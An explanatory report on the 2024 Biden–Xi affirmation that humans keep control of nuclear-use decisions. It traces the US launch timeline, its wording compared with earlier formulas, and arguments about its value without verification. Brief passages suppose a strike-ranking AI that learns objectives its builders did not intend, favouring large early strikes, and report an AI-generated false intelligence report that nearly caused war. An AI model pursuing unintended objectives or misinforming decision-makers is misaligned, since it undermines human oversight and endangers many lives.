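# The 2024 United States–China Affirmation of Human Control over Nuclear-Use Decisions

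## How a nuclear launch decision is made, and where AI can enter it

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Peru, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima affirmation is a political statement not backed by a treaty, and it appears as one sentence in the readouts, the summaries that governments publish after such talks. The American system developed around the possibility of a surprise missile attack, in which one person would decide within a few minutes, relying on sensors and officers, and other people would carry out the decision. Computers are already used at nearly every step, and what artificial intelligence (AI) might change depends on the step.

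Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) refers to the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of an attack, support the decision and transmit the launch order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of about 250 separate systems in American NC3, on the ground, in the air and in space. China's NC3 is far less well documented, so most of the detail below is about the American one.

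### Who can give the order

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons and does not have to seek advice first. According to the Congressional Research Service's note on launch authority, neither military leaders nor Congress need to agree, and neither can overrule the order. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The National Security Council first put the president's sole authority in writing in 1948, according to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists.

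Public evidence about who can authorise nuclear use in China is thin and partly contradictory. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* cites a 2004 Chinese military text suggesting that the decision belongs to the Central Military Commission, which heads the armed forces, or perhaps to its chair alone, now Xi. A weaker source, a copy of the Wikipedia article *Nuclear weapons of China*, says instead that the Communist Party's Politburo and the commission must authorise use jointly. Recent purges have made the distinction between the commission and its chair less important. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* counts only one general left on the commission besides Xi after January 2026, and the Institute for the Study of War now regards the commission as an extension of Xi's will. Xi's consent is therefore almost certainly necessary, but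 outsiders cannot tell whether it is sufficient.

In *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, Cunningham (2020) traces the Chinese system's priorities to 1967 regulations that put the missile force's deployments and operations under the commission's direct control. She describes a force that its leaders intended only for retaliation, which would absorb a nuclear attack, establish that one had happened, and then pass orders down to the launch battalions. When strict control conflicted with the survival of the missiles, Chinese leaders chose control. Leaders of such a force do not need to decide within minutes, though China's alert posture may be changing.

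### Three kinds of software

"AI" is too broad a word for this subject. Fixed-rule automation follows instructions a programmer wrote, such as "if the two codes match, unlock", and an engineer can in principle trace how an input led to an output. A machine-learning classifier learns its rule from examples, by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until it sorts them correctly. It then sorts new cases, for instance into "missile" and "not a missile". *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* explains that people generally cannot read the resulting rule off those numbers, and that the rule captures correlations without explaining why a conclusion holds. A language model also learns from data, in its case text, and it produces text such as a summary, an answer or a draft list of options. It picks up the biases of the text it learned from.

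Mennesson and Harjani, in a 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, note that "AI" in discussions of NC3 generally means trained systems. Militaries have long automated parts of NC3 by other means.

### From the first sensor to the launch keys

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timetable. It assumes a Russian missile attack and counts minutes from the Russian launch.

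Detection takes about one minute. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines, which burn for four to seven minutes, and immediately send the data to early-warning teams. These teams work at NORAD (the joint US and Canadian warning command), Strategic Command or STRATCOM (which runs US nuclear forces) and the Pentagon. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast would escape detection. A classifier could help combine readings from many sensors, a use that *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers plausible. Training one is difficult because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, and Mennesson and Harjani add that secrecy limits the sharing of what data there are. A classifier might mistake space debris or a routine rocket launch for an attack if its training data included nothing similar.

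By minute four, the teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear attack is under way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes how the American system compares two independent kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. But the ground radars detect the missiles only at about minute ten, so the first report must rely on the satellites.

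Assessment is probably where planners would be most tempted to use a trained system, because it involves sorting data under time pressure. But a past accident gives a specific reason for caution. In November 1979, a training tape ended up in an operational American command computer and set off a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI integrating all the warning data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic training tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. Only someone who could look beyond the sensor data would have caught the error, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes people less likely to make that check.

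Decision-support software informs or advises the person who decides but does not carry out the decision. Blair's timetable already includes an example. Between minutes ten and fifteen, computers update their predictions of where the warheads will land while briefers keep the president informed.

If the first assessment is medium or high, staff bring the president and any advisers they can reach into an emergency conference between minutes four and nine. Blair notes that the advisers only listen unless the president asks for their views. Language models could be used here to condense intelligence reports or draft a briefing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, worries that an analyst might use a language model for some purpose outside NC3 and that its output might then feed, unlabelled, into an assessment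 that reaches the conference. He wants analysts to disclose any such use, and he judged the models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence work that informs nuclear decisions.

The STRATCOM commander then has roughly a minute to brief the president on the threat, the response options and their consequences, and to recommend one. Planners prepare these options years ahead, and lawyers review them. They are kept in a "black book" in the case that a military aide carries near the president. If none fits, STRATCOM can draw up a new one, a process it calls adaptive planning. Knight-Boyle reports that planners can do this fairly quickly for a few weapons but could not assemble a new strike of hundreds during a crisis, and that STRATCOM has worked for decades to shorten the process. Speeding up planning is therefore an obvious use for AI. Conventional software can keep target lists current,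 a trained system might find better flight paths for a cruise missile, and a language model might draft courses of action for a commander to compare.

The president deliberates from minute ten to minute seventeen. One choice is to do nothing and wait for the warheads to land. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, there is no serious proposal for a computer to take over this step.

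Once the president has chosen, officers at the Pentagon ask for a code from a card called the "biscuit" to verify the caller's identity. They then put the order into a coded message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons and the codes that authenticate the message. Blair allows until minute twenty for these steps. They follow fixed rules and require exact matches, so a trained model, which gives likely answers, has little to offer. Mistakes are still possible, and Blair knew personally of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

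The launch crews carry out the order. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty land-based missiles. Each crew checks the codes, enters the plan number and turns its keys at the set time. Two crews are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other six officers refuse. On a submarine, four people have to take part. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

The crews are the clearest example of a human in the loop, which means that the system cannot act until a person takes a positive step. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's 2012 wording, which describes weapons that require "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. An example would be a ship's gun that fires at any incoming missile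 its radar finds, while a sailor stands by to switch it off. Knight-Boyle's account of an American launch includes no system of this second kind.

### How many minutes a leader has

A missile from Russian territory takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that, by the Congressional Research Service's figures. Estimates of how much of that time the president would have to decide vary. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three minutes at best. Blair's timetable gives seven. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say less than ten, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* puts the maximum at twelve. The estimates seem to differ mostly because they deduct different amounts of time for warning, briefing and launch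 procedure.

All four figures assume launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack and before it lands. The deadline exists because the land-based missiles sit in silos that an enemy can target. In Blair's timetable, these missiles launch between minutes 22 and 27, just before the first Russian warheads arrive. The American submarines begin firing only at minute 35 or later, after the attack has landed, so a president willing to lose the silos could wait.

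AI might give a leader some more time to decide by speeding up assessment. In Blair's sequence, eight or nine minutes pass between the satellite's detection and the STRATCOM briefing, which is more than the president gets to think. But people spend part of that time getting each other on the line, and no software can make the radar confirmation come before minute ten, because the missiles are not yet in the radars' view.

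None of this applies when a president raises nuclear use without an attack in progress. The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first. Without an attack in progress, there may be days or weeks to deliberate. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that he would have begun by asking why the president was calling. AI would then enter the decision through ordinary intelligence and planning work, much of it outside NC3.

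### What officials have said about AI in use

Officials have said more about limits on AI than about specific systems, and none of the statements quoted here names a system in service. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. He was describing decision support. In May 2026 the Trump administration wrote in its report for a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. In its arms-control white paper of November 2025, China called for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for weapons systems to remain under human control.

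Independent accounts do not establish how nuclear states use AI in their NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its NC3 or its formal decision procedures, though he thought AI was almost certain to spread into neighbouring systems. A month later, Mennesson and Harjani wrote that the United States and China had both been exploring AI in NC3, though neither government's AI policies mentioned it. Both accounts may be right, because a state can explore a use of AI without fielding it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* states that nobody outside knows how any particular country uses AI for any particular command function, and treats only auto-complete in the word processors of the people who write the reports as a nearly certain use.

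A government unwilling to rely on another state's word would need verification, which means gathering evidence, by agreed or national means, that the other state is keeping its commitment. Satellites provided much of this evidence for earlier nuclear arms control because they could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction. Confidence-building measures are less demanding. They are voluntary steps, such as hotlines or notifications, that lower the risk of misreading a rival. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, the State Department said in May 2026 that it had proposed ballistic-missile launch notification and a crisis communication arrangement among the five powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed. A launch notification would let the officers on watch at minute four know that the plume on their screens came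 from a test. The State Department said these efforts "have not yet gained consensus".

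## What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, and what the sentence leaves out

Biden and Xi signed no common text in Lima, so the affirmation exists only in their governments' separate readouts. According to the White House (2024), both men "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's English readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same wording except that "stressed" replaces "affirmed".

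Han and Yang's Chinese report for Xinhua, China's state news agency, follows the ministry's English readout almost paragraph for paragraph. The clause on nuclear weapons is 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, roughly "should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons". On its own, the Chinese could also mean upholding a decision that humans control nuclear use, but the ministry's English has the same meaning as the American sentence. In Chinese the clause ends a long sentence about AI governance, while in both English readouts it is a separate sentence.

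A larger difference is that the American readout goes on to say the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", while China's readout, which the ministry's website dates to 8:28 on 17 November, doesn't mention military AI. But by 12:04 the ministry had also posted a spokesperson's account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). It includes the line on military AI, uses "affirmed" for the nuclear sentence, and lists both among the presidents' "common understandings". Since the ministry used both verbs on the same day, the choice between "stressed" and "affirmed" probably means little.

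Both governments placed the sentence in a paragraph about AI, but neither used the words "artificial intelligence" in the sentence itself. Xinhua's English news item *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) describes human control "instead of AI" over the decision. Whether "instead of AI" belongs in the sentence matters for machines that launch by fixed rules, since they might not count as AI.

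### Sullivan's explanation

According to the White House transcript, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that this was the first time the two countries had made this statement. Asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about a slower problem, that two nuclear powers with strong AI industries might fail to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". He said you have to "start somewhere", and that human control over the decision was a straightforward place to start.

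The official who announced the affirmation described it as nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He distinguished this from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them. He did not present the affirmation as stopping a plan that either side was known to have. He hoped for further steps but declined to predict any.

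### What legal force a readout has

Sullivan also told the reporters that the readout would state the point "as an agreement", but the word does not appear in it. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on Biden's National Security Council, said "I wouldn't call it an agreement" in an interview for ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, though he considered it a win by the standards of US–China arms control diplomacy that the same sentence appeared in two readouts.

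Vaddi's caution seems legally right. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so calling the Lima texts "readouts" does not settle whether they are binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that signed minutes of a meeting of Gulf foreign ministers bound Qatar and Bahrain, because the minutes set out commitments that both had accepted. The case for treating the Lima texts as binding is much weaker. They are two separate documents with no joint signature, and in both the leaders affirm a need but neither government undertakes to do anything.

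When asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would implement the affirmation, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not," and said that the incoming administration would make its own decisions. A treaty would have bound the United States until it withdrew, whoever held office. The affirmation is weaker in form even than the January 2022 statement by the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States (White House, 2022). That was also a political declaration, but the five governments issued a single text, in which they affirmed as "we" that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

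### The route to Lima

The proposal goes back at least to 2021 and the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, the commission advised the government to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It acknowledged that nobody could verify such pledges. It also wanted AI used in parts of the nuclear command system, and a footnote lists early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors.

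Arms control experts had pressed the commission for human control over all decisions involving nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. They also insisted on automated "tripwires" that would block escalatory moves by command systems unless a person approved them. The Association judged that the commission took up all their recommendations "in one form or another", but the commission's pledge covers only the authorisation to use nuclear weapons.

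Chris McGuire worked for the commission and then at the White House. He told ChinaTalk that when he suggested a public statement in mid-2021, Pentagon officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would hand over such a decision. He recalls that the sentence got into American policy almost because they had bigger things to argue about.

The first joint text came on 29 July 2022, when France, Britain and the United States submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In it they promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. They described this as long-standing policy, and the paper does not mention AI. In October the U.S. Department of Defense released the *2022 Nuclear Posture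 Review* (2022), its public account of nuclear policy. The Review says the United States will "in all cases" keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. That sentence ends a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launch, which does not mention AI either, though Vaddi confirms that the drafters had AI in mind.

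By his account Washington then worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from China. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly that Washington, Paris and London had all made the commitment and that he "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", The Edge Malaysia reported. Later that month American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI. VOV World (2024), Vietnam's state radio, reported that observers do not believe the talks covered nuclear decisions. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), the White House had disclosed by September that China was refusing to make the commitment.

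That article covered a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, which drew representatives from nearly 100 countries, according to Fortune (2024). On 10 September about 60 of them endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". Its nuclear passage repeats the wording of the 2022 working paper, including "informing and executing". China did not endorse the blueprint. *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) adds that a Chinese government delegation attended and took part in the ministerial session. The previous year, China had endorsed a more modest "call to action" from the first summit in The Hague, Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*.

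The nuclear passage may not have been why China declined to endorse the blueprint. Some 30 governments that attended declined, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024), and the document covered all military uses of AI. RSIS (2025) highlights its passages on legal review of weapons and on data governance. Still, China turned down a document containing the long formula and accepted a short one less than ten weeks later. When a reporter in Lima asked how Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan would not speak for China. He said only that there had been no such agreement at the leaders' previous summit, in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and that there was one now.

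### The wordings compared

In the working paper, the three governments commit themselves to future conduct by writing "we will maintain". In the Lima sentence, the two leaders affirm a need without saying who will meet it, so a reader has to infer that each government intends to.

The three governments promised "control and involvement", and the Pentagon promised a human "in the loop", meaning that the system cannot act unless a person takes action to allow it. In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed only "control". A state could argue that a human "on the loop", an officer who can stop an automatic launch, has control.

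The two wordings differ most in how much of the process they cover. In Blair's timetable of an American response to a Russian attack, described earlier, "informing" the decision covers the satellite detection, the assessment and the briefing, up to about minute ten. "Executing" it covers the authentication, the coded order and the launch crews, from minute seventeen to minute twenty-seven. The decision itself falls in the seven minutes between. Read literally, the Lima sentence applies only to those seven minutes.

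The longer formula also has a weakness, because each government judges for itself which actions are "critical". A government could decide that software drafting a briefing or proposing a flight path is not critical. The Pentagon's phrase "initiate and terminate" also covers the decision to stop, which the Lima sentence omits. If a machine controlled whether a nuclear exchange ended, it would be hard to call that a decision "to use" nuclear weapons.

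Congress adopted another variant in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The provision, which the Arms Control Association quotes, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It covers execution, which the Lima statement omits, but not the information that reaches the president.

### "Human", "control" and "decision"

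None of these three words has an agreed definition. "Human" could mean the head of state, a general, or a lieutenant to whom a leader has handed authority in advance, so the Lima sentence does not rule out delegation to a subordinate. The Pentagon's version refers to the president's decisions and the working paper to "sovereign" decisions, which at least point to whoever holds national authority.

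"Control" might require only the power to say no. It might also require enough time to decide, enough understanding of the machine's output, or another source of information to check it against. Governments know the word is contested. In December 2024 Russia told the United Nations that it regards human control as an important constraint on AI-enabled weapons, but objected to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define the term.

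"Decision" is the hardest of the three to interpret. It could mean the moment at which a president chooses or the whole process that shapes the choice. Shanahan expects AI to play a larger part both in the systems that carry nuclear information and in the decision-making they support, and warns that the line between the two is already more blurred in some nuclear-armed states than in the United States. A leader who sees only what software has selected still makes a decision, but that selection has already shaped it. The word is also singular, and the readouts don't specify whether it covers each of the many launches in a nuclear war or only the opening one.

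### Five arrangements

The difference between the two wordings is easier to see in specific cases. The table lists five arrangements a state might build, with a verdict on each under the 2022 working paper and under the Lima sentence. China never accepted the 2022 wording, so the middle column is hypothetical for China.

| Arrangement | 2022 working paper | Lima affirmation |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system detects an attack and launches by itself | Breach | Breach, with one possible escape |
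| An officer approves an AI recommendation within a minute | Depends on who checked the recommendation | Probably no breach |
| AI ranks strike options for the leader | No breach if people review the ranking | No breach |
| A launcher fires by fixed rules, with no AI | Breach | Breach on the words, arguable from the context |
| AI retargets missiles after a human order | Breach unless a person approves the changes | Probably no breach |

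Both wordings seem to forbid the usual example, an AI system that launches on its own warning. Under the Lima wording, however, a leader might switch on such a system during a crisis and claim that this was the decision to use nuclear weapons, with the machine merely carrying it out if its conditions were met. The working paper rules out that argument because it also requires human involvement in executing a decision. The best reply under the Lima wording is that a person who switches on the machine does not yet know whether there will be an attack, and so has not decided to answer one. That reply seems persuasive, but the readouts do not oblige a government to accept it.

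The officer with one minute has taken a positive step. If control means the power to refuse, that step meets the Lima affirmation, however little the officer understood and even though the officer is not the head of state. The working paper also covers the recommendation, because it informs the decision. A government could fairly claim human involvement if analysts had examined the warning data and the system's reasoning before the recommendation went up, but not if the output went straight from the sensors to the officer's screen. Neither text sets a minimum time for human involvement.

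A system that ranks strike options leaves the choice with the leader, so the Lima affirmation does not cover it. The 2022 wording probably applies, because it is hard to argue that a ranked list is not critical to informing the choice, especially when a leader has a few minutes and a dozen options. But that wording still permits the system, because it requires people in the process and does not ban AI. McGuire complains that the pledge is often misstated as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong". A planning staff that reviewed the ranking and could change it would probably meet the requirement.

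The wording of the affirmation covers launchers that follow fixed rules, but its context suggests that it may concern only AI. Suppose a computer fires when radiation sensors detect nuclear explosions and the command post stops answering. No person controls the decision when it is made, and neither wording mentions AI, so both forbid such a launcher as written. But the Lima sentence appears in a paragraph about AI, Sullivan described it as a statement about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine", and Xinhua's English summary adds a reference to AI. A government that wanted to keep the launcher could argue that the presidents were talking only about AI. This argument would be weaker than the plain text, but the government could keep making it because there is no agreed interpretation and nobody to rule on one.

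Retargeting after a human order is the least settled case. In Vaddi's example of how it might arise, a president approves an option to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous systems already in the region then hunt for the mobile launchers, with no further approval for each strike. He stresses that the United States has no such autonomy in its nuclear delivery systems now, and he is thinking some thirty years ahead. This would conflict with the 2022 wording, because choosing a new target is part of executing the order. Under the Lima wording, the human has already decided to use nuclear weapons, and the machine decides only where. But the target determines who dies and whether the other side sees the strike as limited, so it is odd to treat it as a detail.

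McGuire, a former official who helped start the American policy, is clear only that the first decision to use nuclear weapons "has to be made by a human". His reason is that nobody has used them since 1945. After that first decision, he expects AI to make many others, potentially including some about further nuclear use. His opinion binds neither government, but it suggests that people close to the drafting of the Lima sentence can hold the permissive reading in good faith.

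### A narrow commitment

The Lima affirmation is a narrow commitment, a promise about one specified use of AI. It concerns who makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it applies equally to well-designed and badly designed systems. Keeping it does not depend on an AI system's objectives, meaning whatever the system's training has pushed it to achieve, which may differ from what its builders wanted.

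If engineers trained the system that ranks strike options on simulated wars and scored it by the number of enemy launchers destroyed, it might learn to favour large, early strikes, because those destroy the most. The president would still choose, so the state would comply with the affirmation even though a machine with a dangerous objective shaped the president's options. If engineers instead somehow built a system whose objectives exactly matched the president's, and the president trusted it, the state would still break the affirmation by letting it launch alone, however good its objectives were.

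The promise is easier to state and agree to because two governments can discuss who gives a launch order without first settling how anyone could determine a trained system's objectives, a question on which they might make no progress. The broader lines of the American readout, on improving AI safety and developing military AI prudently, could in principle cover those objectives, but they don't specify any conduct that would violate them.

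McGuire is inclined to add a similar promise to renounce fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems. He points to American worries about Poseidon, Russia's unmanned nuclear-armed torpedo, and thinks a state would lose little by giving up such weapons because they add little to what land-based missiles and crewed systems already do. This promise would cover much of the retargeting case without either side having to explain to the other how its software chooses a target.

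## The case that the affirmation is useful without verification

A promise this narrow can be worth having without inspectors if neither government wants to break it. On this view, the Lima affirmation is useful even if it restrains no one, because it puts on record something both governments already want, and their officials can build on it later.

### Why the promise might keep itself

Arms control usually needs verification because a state can gain by cheating. If two states promise to stop at 1,000 warheads each and one secretly builds 500 more, it gains an advantage over the other. By contrast, a state that gives a machine launch authority takes on much of the danger itself, because a false launch would bring retaliation on its own cities.

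Roughly, a government does better to keep people in charge of nuclear launches than to rely on an automated system as long as qL is greater than g. Here q is the chance in any one year that the system launches in response to an attack that isn't happening, L is what the country would lose in the retaliation, and g is the system's annual value as insurance against a surprise attack that kills the leaders before they can respond. L is close to the loss of the whole country, so even a q of one in ten thousand means a large expected annual loss. The inequality doesn't depend on the rival's promise or on anyone's ability to check it. An American president who thinks Xi can make this calculation therefore has some reason to expect him to keep people in charge, even without inspecting Chinese command posts.

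The argument is weakest on g. A government that seriously fears a strike on its leaders may value the insurance highly, and its engineers may persuade it that q is tiny. The argument depends on the assumption that neither Washington nor Beijing is in that position.

So far officials have talked as if the assumption holds. The Pentagon staff who heard McGuire's proposal in 2021 wondered why anyone would hand over such a decision, and Vaddi told ChinaTalk that the matching readouts at least show that the two countries "share the same intent". A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence policy magazine, argues that both governments may want to win the AI race but neither wants an accidental war set off by AI. According to the article, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between them in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. The Lima sentence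 would not have covered that case, because the software misinformed people but did not launch anything. Such a scare still gives both governments a reason to take the wider subject seriously.

### What the sentence adds

Even if both governments would keep people in charge anyway, the affirmation may be useful because officials can now quote it. An American diplomat who hears of a worrying Chinese system can ask how it fits with what Xi affirmed, without first having to argue that the subject is legitimate. A Chinese officer who dislikes a plan to automate part of the launch process could quote the same words inside his own ministry. There is no public example of either, so this benefit is possible but unproven.

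States have found it hard to agree on wording about human control. Government experts in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). In 2025 most of the states involved endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". India and Israel still had reservations, partly because they were unsure whether it applied to the design of weapons or only to their use, and the United States denied that existing law requires such control. The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on defines none of its terms, which is a weakness but probably also why they could agree on it.

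American officials stress China's participation more than any other benefit. McGuire says the Chinese are "rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy", and the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) noted after the Lima meeting that China had never made such a statement before. Having made the affirmation, China will find it somewhat harder to refuse all discussion of nuclear decisions.

To make the affirmation, neither government had to give up a weapon, show the other a system or slow its research. War on the Rocks doubts that anything more ambitious is available for now. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. AI software has both civilian and military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect, and governments unsure what the technology will be worth to them are reluctant to accept limits on it. If War on the Rocks is right,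 the Lima affirmation should be compared with no statement at all, since no verified treaty was available.

### The Cold War precedents

The historical support comes from the confidence-building measures that the United States and the Soviet Union adopted while their arsenals were growing.

Washington and Moscow set up the first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. The hotline was a teletype link. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used it to explain to Moscow that American carrier aircraft had taken off towards the fighting to help the USS *Liberty*, an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked. Washington used it again during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war.

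The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other at close range, and a collision or a nervous gunner could have started a conflict neither government wanted. The agreement required ships to stay clear of the other side's formations and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. It also required days of advance warning for exercises that might endanger shipping. Officers of the two navies met every year to review the incidents.

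In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry, whose staff exchange standard notifications of events such as missile launches. War on the Rocks traces the centres to the Washington–Moscow hotline. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, and on 31 October 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

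None of these arrangements limited how many weapons either side had. They lasted because both sides found them useful, and the article takes this as grounds for some optimism about the United States, China and AI. It adds that once rivals share expectations about behaviour, a departure from them can serve as an early warning.

That last benefit carries over least well to the Lima affirmation, which creates an expectation that either country could violate without outsiders seeing it. An American destroyer's crew could see a Soviet captain aim his guns at them, and Washington would have known at once if Moscow had stopped answering the hotline. But if an engineer in China or the United States connected a sensor network to a launch system, nobody outside that country would see it. In this respect the affirmation is more like the unverified pledges of the 1990s, in which nuclear states promised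 to stop aiming missiles at one another.

The Cold War measures also gave particular people instructions, such as which message a watch officer should send or how far away a captain should stay. The Lima sentence gives officers no instructions, so it is less a confidence-building measure than a reason to negotiate such measures.

China's record with hotlines is a further difficulty. The Soviet Union kept using its hotline with Washington in 1967 and 1973, when states it armed were at war with a state Washington supported. Beijing suspended its military hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to restore it but made little use of it afterwards, according to *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, a UA.News summary of reporting by the *South China Morning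 Post*. Beijing has suspended the line partly to show anger, so it might do so again in a crisis over Taiwan, when the line would matter most. Russia also announced in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a set of European rules on military transparency.

### Whether a free promise tells anyone anything

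The obvious objection is that the Lima affirmation is not evidence of either government's intentions, because a government planning to automate nuclear launches could have made it as easily as one that was not.

Game theorists use "cheap talk" for messages that require no sacrifice from the sender, and such messages can still work when the speaker and the listener want the same outcome. If a friend says she will wait at the north entrance of the station, you believe her because she would gain nothing by lying. The inequality above suggests that Washington and Beijing also want the same outcome, so the promise may well be sincere. However, the promise is most believable when it is least needed. Your friend told you something you couldn't have guessed, but Xi's words only confirmed the view of any American analyst who already believed that China had no wish to automate a launch.

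An analyst might learn little from the affirmation, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the analyst was 95% sure before Lima that China had no plan for automatic launch. Suppose also that China would make the affirmation with probability 0.9 if it had no such plan, and with probability 0.6 if it had a secret one, because it would fear embarrassment if the plan came out. By Bayes' rule, the affirmation should raise the analyst's confidence to just under 97%. If China would be equally likely to make the affirmation in either case, the analyst's confidence should stay at 95%.

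So the information depends on the gap between 0.9 and 0.6, which depends on how likely the planner thinks exposure is. Without any means of checking, exposure is unlikely and the gap shrinks. Verification may therefore be unnecessary to make the governments keep the promise, but still necessary for the promise to reassure anyone who doubts it.

The better reply to the objection is that Beijing gave something up by making the promise. Washington asked for it publicly in May 2024, and Beijing was still refusing in September. If Beijing had seen no downside, it would have had little reason to hold out, unless it wanted more in return. If China normally avoids discussing nuclear policy with the United States, then starting to do so was itself a concession. An advocate who uses this reply can't also say that Beijing gave up nothing, but can consistently argue that making the promise took a modest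 concession even though keeping it is easy. On that account, Washington learned that Beijing would discuss the subject, but it learned next to nothing about Chinese command systems.

### Restatements since Lima

The affirmation came when Biden had only weeks left in office, and Sullivan had no assurance that Donald Trump would honour it. If it is useful in the way its defenders think, it should have lasted beyond Biden's presidency, and other governments or later negotiators should have adopted it.

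The American principle survived. The Trump administration's May 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference kept the "human in the loop" promise but left out the words "all actions critical to", which the Pentagon had used in 2022. Without that phrase, the government loses its freedom to decide which actions count as critical. But the promise also no longer requires a human to take part in *each* such action, so a government could argue that one person somewhere in the chain is enough. The formula is Washington's own and predates the Lima meeting, so its survival shows continuity in American policy and is weaker evidence that the joint sentence is useful.

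China returned to the subject in its arms-control white paper of November 2025. Besides asking that humans take ultimate responsibility, Beijing called it essential that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". This passage is broader than the Lima sentence because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer about the decision to use a weapon, since unauthorised action by a weapon is a different problem from a machine deciding to use one. The Arms Control Association, which collects official statements on this subject, quotes no repetition of the Lima sentence from the white paper. It quotes 2026 conference reports by the United States, Russia and France, but none by China.

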